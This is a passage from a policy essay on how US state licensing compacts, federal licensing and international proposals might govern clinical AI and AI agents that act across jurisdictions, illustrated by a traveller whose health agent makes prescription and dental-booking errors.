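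Some opponents of Idaho's bill object to the new bureaucracy. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, rated the bill −6, partly because it would create an 11-member board with its own staff and rules.

### The medical compact, step by step

No one appears to have proposed extending a licensure compact to AI. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* uses "compact" to mean a settlement between the states and the federal government. The doctors' compact is still a useful test of the idea, because each of its steps depends on a fact about doctors that may not be true of AI.

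A doctor first chooses a state of principal licence, usually where she lives or works. An AI has no residence, so the compact would need to link it to a state through the company behind it. The deployer is a better choice than the developer, because the deployer designs the service and deals with patients, while the developer may not know that a clinic is using its model. The deployer's state of incorporation would be a poor basis for the link, because a company can incorporate where it has no office.

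The location of a company's main office is a better test, and is close to what Europe uses for telemedicine. But a foreign company might not have a main office in any state in the compact. It could qualify instead by having a quarter of its patients in one state, as a doctor can by doing a quarter of her work there, but a service with patients spread evenly over 40 states would not reach that share. Companies can also move more easily than doctors, and a state that hopes to attract AI businesses has a reason to be lenient when it examines them.

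The home board then verifies the doctor's education, examination results and criminal record. The criminal record check has an equivalent for AI in the Cicero Institute's model law, which requires background checks on a company's responsible officials and on anyone who owns at least 10 per cent of it. An AI's clinical competence is harder to verify. State boards already relied on the same national examinations for doctors before they joined the medical compact, but they have no common test for AI.

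Even with a common test, the result could soon be out of date, because a developer can replace an AI's underlying model overnight, whereas a doctor keeps her degree for life. The letter of qualification would therefore have to name the version the board examined and specify which changes require a new examination. A new model should require one and a redesigned screen should not, but a change to the AI's instructions could be trivial or dangerous.

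The model law requires companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, but exempts components they cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model. For many services, that would exempt the most important part. The AMA's delegates asked for stricter rules for insurers' AI, with an audit at least once a year and after any material change. A compact could require the same audits for clinical AI.

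Next, the other states issue licences without repeating the home board's checks. The fees deter some doctors but would hardly matter to a company. At the $650 quoted for California, licences in all 46 member jurisdictions would cost about $30,000. Repeated clinical trials would be much more expensive. Utah's plan requires physicians to check every decision for Doctronic's first 1,250 patients. If all 50 states did the same, physicians would have to check every decision for 62,500 patients.

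Some of that repetition would be useful. If 1,250 patients came to no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 400. With 62,500 patients, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 20,000. A compact should therefore pool the results of trials in several states instead of relying on one state's small trial. Pooling would work only if the states had tested the same version of the AI on similar patients.

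A licensed doctor must follow the law of the state where the patient is. Software might do this better than a doctor can, because a company can program a separate set of rules for each state, but the software would still need the patient's location.

Discipline is the most difficult step. When a doctor loses her compact licences, her patients have to find another doctor. If the home state of a widely used AI revoked its licence, every patient in every member state could lose the service on the same day. In towns without doctors, there might be no one to take over. The model law requires each company to have a shutdown plan that moves patient records within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to renew their prescriptions.

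The case for stopping an AI in every member state at once is stronger than it is for a doctor. If an AI misjudges a drug interaction in Indiana, the same version will probably do so in Ohio, whereas a surgeon who makes a mistake in Indiana may work well in Ohio. The compact should distinguish such dangers from local breaches, such as failing to give a notice that only Indiana requires. When a function is dangerous, boards could immediately stop it in all member states and leave the rest of the AI running. They would also need to make keeping human clinicians available a condition of the company's licence.

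Without such limits, boards might be afraid to act. Suspending one doctor affects hundreds or thousands of patients, but suspending an AI could affect millions, and the company would point this out. A state that opposed autonomous AI might instead be tempted to suspend one too readily. Under the rules for doctors, one hostile board could interrupt the service for up to 90 days in states that were satisfied with it.

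A compact for AI might also need the consent of Congress, which existing licensing compacts have done without. The model law describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service, not a federally regulated device. But federal law determines what counts as a device, and Public Citizen's letter cites legal scholars who think autonomous prescribing systems probably qualify. States that jointly licensed such systems could be entering a field Congress already regulates.

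### The four questions

The opening section's four questions give different answers for each licensing authority.

| | Each state | A compact | The federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people know whose rules apply? | Only if they know where the patient is | The same for treatment, but one home board checks the company | Yes for competence, but location still matters for state rules |
| Can the authority enforce its decisions? | Within its own borders | In all member states | Nationwide |
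| Does the system protect the people affected? | Through a local board, which may lack experts | Through local boards, if the home board is careful | Through one expert office, which may be far from patients |
| Can a company obey all the rules? | Usually, but at the cost of repeated tests | Yes, with fewer tests, but some states may still ban the service | Yes, but bans remain unless Congress overrides them |

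Licensing helps most against companies that want to operate legally, whichever authority issues the licence. If a foreign website never applied for a licence, a state, a compact or a national regulator would have none to revoke. The federal government could do more than a state to stop drugs arriving by post, but that power wouldn't help against online advice, which involves no shipment.

The strongest argument for federal licensing is expertise. Fifty state boards would struggle to hire enough people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and each would examine much the same systems. AI health companies are already lobbying for a single national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. But a mistake by one federal office would expose patients in every state, and no other regulator would have examined the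 AI. Unlike the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal AI office would not run the service or hold the patients' records, so it would need state boards or clinics to tell it when something went wrong.

State boards can more easily find the people affected by a clinical AI, including those who never used it. Suppose an AI wrongly tells a man that his cough is not tuberculosis, and he infects a colleague. She may not know the service exists. Her local health department would probably discover the connection, and a board in the same state could act on it. Under a federal licence, she would need a similar local route for complaints.

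### Where states already agree

States have joined compacts when they already agreed on who was qualified, which is why the nurses' compact stalled until its members adopted common requirements. With common requirements, states had little reason to doubt one another's checks, so they could stop repeating them.

Compacts have not made states agree about what care should be legal. The medical compact does not resolve the dispute between New York and Texas over abortion pills, and states are similarly divided over clinical AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that states, including Maine and Arizona, continued to restrict autonomous clinical decisions in 2026. The Cicero Institute itself contrasts its plan with laws in California, Colorado and Illinois. An Illinois board could accept every test result from Utah and still be unable to license an AI therapist.

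It therefore makes sense to create a common test first. A federal office would be well placed to run it, but the FSMB could develop one with willing states if Congress did not act. States could accept the results and still decide for themselves whether an AI may prescribe, provide therapy or work without a doctor. This would remove most of the duplicated work that a compact is meant to remove, without requiring Illinois to accept Utah's policy on AI.

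States that reached similar answers could later form a compact. Utah, Idaho and Iowa might be early members if all three decided to license autonomous AI. Their residents could then keep using the same service when they travelled between them. A Utah resident who flew to Chicago would still lose access to her AI therapist when she landed.

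## Proposals for AI agents that act in several places at once

A clinical AI licence suits a service with a defined job, such as renewing prescriptions, but a general agent can renew a prescription in one country and book a dentist in another within the same minute. Several proposals for who should govern such an agent lead to very different results for the same trip abroad.

### One traveller and six jurisdictions

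A man who lives in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, is spending a month in Berlin. He uses a health agent from a company in California, which runs it on servers in Ireland. He takes apixaban, a drug that slows blood clotting, and will need more when he gets home. The agent renews the prescription itself and sends it to a pharmacy in New Jersey, which mails the tablets to his house. He also has a toothache and will be in Salzburg at the weekend, so the agent books a dental clinic there and fills in the clinic's medical questionnaire.

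The agent makes two mistakes. It copies the dose from an old prescription, although the man's doctor has since halved it, and it leaves apixaban off the questionnaire. The dentist takes out a tooth without the usual precautions, and the man bleeds so heavily that he needs hospital treatment in Salzburg. Meanwhile, tablets of the wrong strength are waiting for him in Pittsburgh.

Under every proposal, Austria regulates the dentist and New Jersey regulates the pharmacy. The proposals differ on which jurisdiction regulates the agent and the company that offers it.

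| Proposal | Responsible authority | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | Germany, where he gave the instructions | Harm in Pittsburgh and Salzburg, which Germany has little reason to investigate |
| Place of effect | Pennsylvania for the tablets, Austria for the questionnaire | A shared cause of both mistakes, which neither may notice |
| Provider's home, with mutual recognition | California | People elsewhere, if California supervises badly |
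| Conflict-of-laws rules | A court, after the injury | Testing, licensing and other ways to prevent the injury |
| Agents that apply local law | No new authority, because the company's software selects the law | Cases where the software selects the wrong law, or two laws conflict |
| Agent identities | A registry, which shows who answers for the agent | Which law that person or company must follow |
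| Certification of whole jurisdictions | The American regulator, under international review | Compensation, and companies too small for the rules to cover |

### The user's location or the place of effect

In a video consultation, the patient usually asks for treatment and receives it in the same place. The traveller asked his agent for the renewal in Berlin but will take the tablets in Pittsburgh. A strict patient-location rule would give Germany jurisdiction because he was there when he asked, even though the prescription went to an American pharmacy and nobody in Germany is at risk.

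A rule based on the place of effect fits better. Pennsylvania would govern the renewal and Austria the questionnaire, so each authority would deal with the harm on its own territory. The company can also apply this rule more easily here than to a chatbot, whose advice a user might follow anywhere. The pharmacy needs a delivery address and the clinic has a fixed one, so the company knows both places before the agent acts and does not have to track the man's phone. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, already works partly this way.

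But an address shows only where the company expects an action to take effect. The man might pack the tablets and overdose in Canada. A company whose agent can order and book anywhere would also come under the laws of almost every country, including many it has never considered. Most of those countries would have no licence to revoke or assets to seize if the company broke their laws.

Splitting supervision by effect can also hide the cause of a problem. Regulators in Pennsylvania might hear about the wrong dose and those in Austria about the missing drug. Both mistakes could come from one fault in how the agent reads medical histories, but each authority would see only one of them.

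### The provider's home, with mutual recognition

If California supervised the agent and other jurisdictions accepted its approval, one authority would receive both reports and could look for a common cause. As in European telemedicine after the DrSmile ruling (C-115/24), the company would not need to know where the man was.

However, mutual recognition requires an approval that other jurisdictions can recognise. A doctor in Portugal has a national registration, backed by EU rules on training. California issues no equivalent registration for AI health agents, and other jurisdictions have not agreed on what one should certify.

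*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that such an agreement is far off. The twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, South Korea and Singapore, mostly regulate the same subjects and draw on the same few international texts, but they differ on almost everything else, including which models they regulate. Seventeen define the models they cover. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. One country's law can therefore cover a model that another's does not, in which case the second country has no approval for the first to recognize. These rules also mostly concern models, and agreement on agents, which take actions as well, is probably harder.

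A company can also change its home jurisdiction by making a subsidiary elsewhere responsible for some of its users. The company here could make an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Users in Berlin and Pittsburgh could then have identical software under different home authorities. The Irish servers would not make Ireland responsible if the rule followed Europe's definition of establishment, under which servers don't count.

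### Conflict-of-laws rules

When a private dispute involves several countries, courts use conflict-of-laws rules to decide whose law applies. In the European Union, Rome I covers contracts, and Rome II covers most injuries and other wrongs outside a contract. One advantage of these rules is that courts already use them. Another is that a judge can consider each claim separately instead of applying one law to all of them.

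Suppose the man sues in Austria and the court accepts the case. His contract with the clinic probably names no governing law. If so, Austrian law applies under Rome I because the clinic is based there. His contract with the agent's company names Californian law. Rome I allows that choice, but he keeps Pennsylvania's mandatory consumer protections if the company directed its business there. An Austrian judge might therefore have to apply both Californian and Pennsylvanian law to the subscription contract.

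The injury claim against the company is harder, because lawyers could argue for three different laws before the court considered whether the agent was at fault. Rome II's general rule applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, which is Austria. But its separate rule for defective products starts with the law of the victim's home if the manufacturer marketed the product there. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product. If the court also treated the agent as a product under Rome II, Pennsylvania's law would probably govern the claim. The court could depart from either rule if the case had a manifestly closer connection with another place, perhaps California because of the subscription.

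The HCCH discussed a related problem in a December 2024 paper. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed victims of some online harms to sue in every country where they suffered damage, but only for the damage suffered there. An expert told a European Parliament committee that this "mosaic" approach would be untenable for disputes in virtual worlds, and suggested letting victims sue where their personal life is centred. AI agents could cause the same difficulty. If one wrongly sent a patient's records to forty clinics in ten countries, the patient might have ten separate claims, each too small to justify a lawyer's fee.

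International bodies have made more progress on whether an agent's contracts are valid. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. According to the HCCH's January 2026 paper, the model law recognises contracts that automated systems form and perform. In a country that enacted that law, neither the traveller nor the clinic could reject the booking merely because no human had read it. The European Law Institute, a research body, has proposed that consumer law still apply when a digital assistant negotiates a contract.

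Neither text says which country's consumer law should apply. The HCCH would be a natural body to draft an answer, but it ranks this work below central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens. Its secretariat proposed to report again in 2027, when member states could decide whether to go beyond monitoring.

Even a complete set of conflict rules would leave some questions unanswered. Rome I and Rome II cover civil and commercial disputes and exclude administrative matters, so they do not determine whether the agent needed a licence to renew the prescription or who should have tested the agent first. They would help the man recover his hospital costs, but they would not have prevented the bleeding.

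### Agents that work out the local law

A company could instead program the agent to identify which law applies before each action and follow it. A practical reason to try this, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), is that an agent that takes consequential actions will either comply with the law or break it, whatever its legal status, and holding the person behind it liable afterwards may be difficult.

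*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests giving agents regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law and instructions for choosing between them. Under one version of this idea, an agent would follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same task, whether or not those rules legally apply to AI. The agent would then probably refuse the traveller's renewal, because a human would need a licence to prescribe for him and the agent does not have one. It could still ask his doctor, who would know about the lower dose, to renew the prescription.

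Blycha and colleagues propose a more detailed mechanism, in which separate software checks each proposed action against contracts that the responsible companies have signed before the agent acts. A clause in those contracts lists the relevant jurisdictions, and the details of the action, such as the other party's location and the type of data, determine which legal provisions apply. The software then allows the action, refuses it, refers it to a responsible person or passes it to another control system. It also records which version of each provision it used. In Salzburg, such a check might have required the man to confirm his list of medicines before the agent submitted the questionnaire, and he might have noticed that apixaban was missing.

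Some evidence suggests that software outside the model can enforce local rules. Blycha and colleagues describe tests at Flinders University in Australia, where researchers placed a layer of fixed controls between users and four leading models. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses for South Australia and Victoria, and the researchers switched it between the two states by changing a configuration file. However, they had to specify the state themselves, so the tests do not show that software can choose the jurisdiction. The researchers also recommended the layer only for single answers, not for agents.

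The difficult part is choosing which law applies. For the renewal, the man's location suggests German law, the delivery address suggests Pennsylvania law, and the pharmacy suggests New Jersey law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* considers dividing the task so that one agent identifies the court, another finds the applicable law, and a third reviews the result. All three would still have to interpret the same ambiguous rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say. In practice, the company would often decide because it writes the software, and it has an interest in choosing whichever law lets the agent proceed.

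One proposal is to program the agent to follow the strictest law among the jurisdictions connected to its activity. This works for warnings and record-keeping, where complying with one law rarely breaks another. But if any connected jurisdiction banned a service, the agent would have to refuse to provide it, even if all the others allowed it.

The database would also have gaps. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that most official registers do not send machine-readable notice when a law changes. So far, governments have mainly translated simple rules, such as those for tax and benefits, into code. Applying a duty to take reasonable care of a patient still requires judgement.

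### Identities that lead to a responsible party

These proposals work only if authorities can find the person or company that has to obey. The Californian company is easy to find because the man pays it every month, but somebody who runs an agent on a home computer may not be.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that links agents to verified people without revealing who they are. The system's builders and operators wrote the paper, and they planned a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. It works as follows:

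1. A person proves their identity once to a service that the Ministry of Public Security operates.
2. The service sends a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number without the person's name.
3. The second agency links that number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues a credential.
4. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents proof that a verified person stands behind it, and the service keeps a record.
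5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel the second agency to reveal the reference number and the ministry to match it to a name.

Neither the businesses involved nor either agency alone can identify the person, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a state with the power to compel both agencies can. Registration is voluntary under current law, though businesses may refuse agents that lack the credential.

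If a similar system worked worldwide, the Salzburg clinic could reject bookings from agents that aren't linked to anyone. A Chinese agent identity is not automatically recognized in Europe. He and colleagues compare it to a Chinese identity card, which is not valid as a travel document. Using an agent identity abroad would require a recognition agreement or a separate international system, and neither exists.

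They predict that countries with strong legal safeguards will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split along this line. American experience suggests that places with similar safeguards could split too. New York and Texas both have independent courts, but New York's shield law still forbids its officials to help Texas act against a doctor who mails abortion pills there. A state that considers an agent's work lawful may be equally unwilling to name the agent's owner.

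Blycha and colleagues' plan addresses the technical side of this problem. Each country would run its own registry, and anyone with that registry's public key could verify its records. But a clinic still could not make a foreign registrar disclose the owner's name, even after verifying the record.

An identity may also lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect some people to sell or lend their verified identities, as happens with other real-name systems. Each person proves their identity only once, so one willing stranger could register any number of agents. Victims cannot look up the owner and must persuade an authority to begin a trace. An Austrian patient might have to ask the Austrian police to request a trace from the Chinese authorities over a dispute worth a few hundred euros.

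### Certification of whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country had written agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still supervise companies, but the organization could monitor companies for countries that lacked the staff. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

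Under this arrangement, the home country still supervises, but an outside body reviews its regulator's work, so Austria could rely on the American regulator. The United States would also have a reason to protect foreigners, because its companies could lose access to foreign markets if it neglected them. Members could make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate.

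Other industries provide precedents. The United States assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, separately from any assessment of the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reviews countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They caution that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

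The plan suits the traveller's case less well. Trager and colleagues focus on models powerful enough to threaten public safety, and suggest licensing those trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier law. The Californian company, however, trains no models of its own. The organisation could extend its standards to such companies, but it would then have to judge how the United States regulates medicine, and the fifty states do most of that regulation.

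Trade limits are also poorly suited to ordinary mistakes. Austria is unlikely to block American AI products over a badly completed dental form. Customs officers can't stop an agent's booking request at the border as they can an aircraft part, and Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development. They also warn that the plan could fail if an important market left.

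They wanted governments to begin at a global summit and settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held that summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it produced a declaration and no such organisation. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start without waiting for a wider agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, still cites the plan, but no group of governments appears to have adopted it. Given the differences between the twenty jurisdictions, even agreeing on minimum standards would probably take time.

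### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Medical law usually starts with a patient who asked for care, but an AI agent can also harm people who have never heard of it. Suppose the traveller's agent provisionally reserves appointments at three Salzburg clinics and releases two of them the night before. A local woman with an infected tooth may find every clinic full. She has no contract with the company and no medical relationship with anyone. The patient-location rule does not cover her because she is not the agent's patient, and under a rule based on the traveller's home, she would have to complain in Pennsylvania.

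The problem grows when many copies of the agent act at once. A doctor can treat only so many people in a day, so a bad habit spreads slowly. If 400 visitors to Salzburg used the same agent during a festival, it would reserve 1,200 appointments and leave 800 unused. Each reservation might be legal. A clinic would see only its own cancellations, but the company could see the whole pattern in its records.

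Agents also delegate differently from doctors. When a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon, the surgeon has a licence too and can refuse the case. The Californian agent might pass the booking to an Austrian company's agent, which might use a translation agent from India. If the translated booking left out apixaban, all three companies could say that their own software had worked as intended. Under the DrSmile ruling, each act of remote care is assigned to its provider's country. That is manageable with one clinic and one dentist, but with several suppliers, investigators would first have to find out which agent did what.

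Identity systems only partly help with this. In the Chinese system, sub-agents can share the main agent's key, and outsiders then cannot tell their actions apart. A trace identifies the person responsible for the group but not the agent that made the mistake.

Stopping a chain is also difficult. Under Blycha and colleagues' plan, withdrawing the main agent's authority would cancel every credential that its sub-agents derived from it. But a business that had not yet learned of the cancellation could keep accepting a credential until it expired, and businesses outside the system might never check. Under the common law of agency, the traveller could even be bound by a booking that an agent made after he withdrew its authority, if he had presented it as authorised and the clinic did not know of the withdrawal.

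A medical board examines one doctor's career, but an agent may combine one company's model with another's service. Suppose a French developer supplies the Californian company's model and updates it overnight. The agent could start misreading prescriptions the next morning even though the Californian company has changed nothing. The home authority would have jurisdiction over the service but might not know about the update.

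Agents can also change without an update, as they accumulate memory and adapt to feedback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete list of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would also help determine which authorities should be involved, because it records where an agent can cause harm as well as where its users live.

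### Dividing duties between home and host

No single jurisdiction can do all the work of regulating these agents, so it makes sense to divide it between a home authority and a host authority. The home authority should handle testing, incident reports and model changes. The host authority should decide which services are allowed on its territory and what remedies people receive there. The nurses' compact already divides authority in a similar way.

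The home authority should test the agent because the agent's ability to read a prescription does not change at a border. The home authority can also demand the company's records and inspect its systems.

Incident reports should go there too, wherever the harm occurs. California would then receive the reports from both Pittsburgh and Salzburg and might find their common cause. It should have to share the reports promptly with every jurisdiction where the agent operates.

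When a model's developer and deployer are in different places, both home authorities need to oversee changes to the model. The French developer would have to notify the French authority and the companies that use its model of a significant update. The Californian company would then repeat its own tests and report the results to the Californian authority. This would prevent each authority from assuming that the other had checked the update, though some bad updates would still get through.

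The host jurisdiction's duties depend more on local values, which is why Illinois can ban AI therapy while Utah allows it. Its officials also answer to the people affected by their decisions.

For an agent's actions, the host should normally be the place where the company can expect an action to take effect. The user's location would remain the better test for advice. Pennsylvania would decide whether an AI may renew a prescription for delivery to Pittsburgh, and Austria would decide whether an agent may complete a medical questionnaire for a clinic in Salzburg. Germany would have almost no role, which seems right because the man only typed a message there. The woman who could not find a dentist could complain to an Austrian authority, even though she had never used the agent.

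Remedies should focus on compensation, because it is easier to enforce across borders than punishment. A host jurisdiction could also require foreign companies to carry insurance that pays local victims. It would also need the power to suspend an agent's dangerous functions on its own territory without waiting for the home authority.

The strongest objection is that testing and permission are not really separate. Suppose California finds that an agent renews the wrong dose once in 20,000 prescriptions. A state where many people have no regular doctor might reasonably accept that risk, because the alternative is often no prescription at all, while Austria might reject it. If California's test ends in a simple pass, California has made that choice for Austria. But separating testing from permission saves no work if Austria can ignore the pass and demand its own tests.

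The home authority should therefore publish the agent's error rates for each task instead of a single verdict, and each host should set its own limit. A host could then refuse the service without repeating the test. It would still have to trust the home authority's figures, and that authority may be reluctant to publish results that reflect badly on a large local employer. Outside audits and occasional tests by sceptical hosts would help. These would bring back some of the duplication that the division is meant to remove, though probably much less than fifty complete sets of tests.
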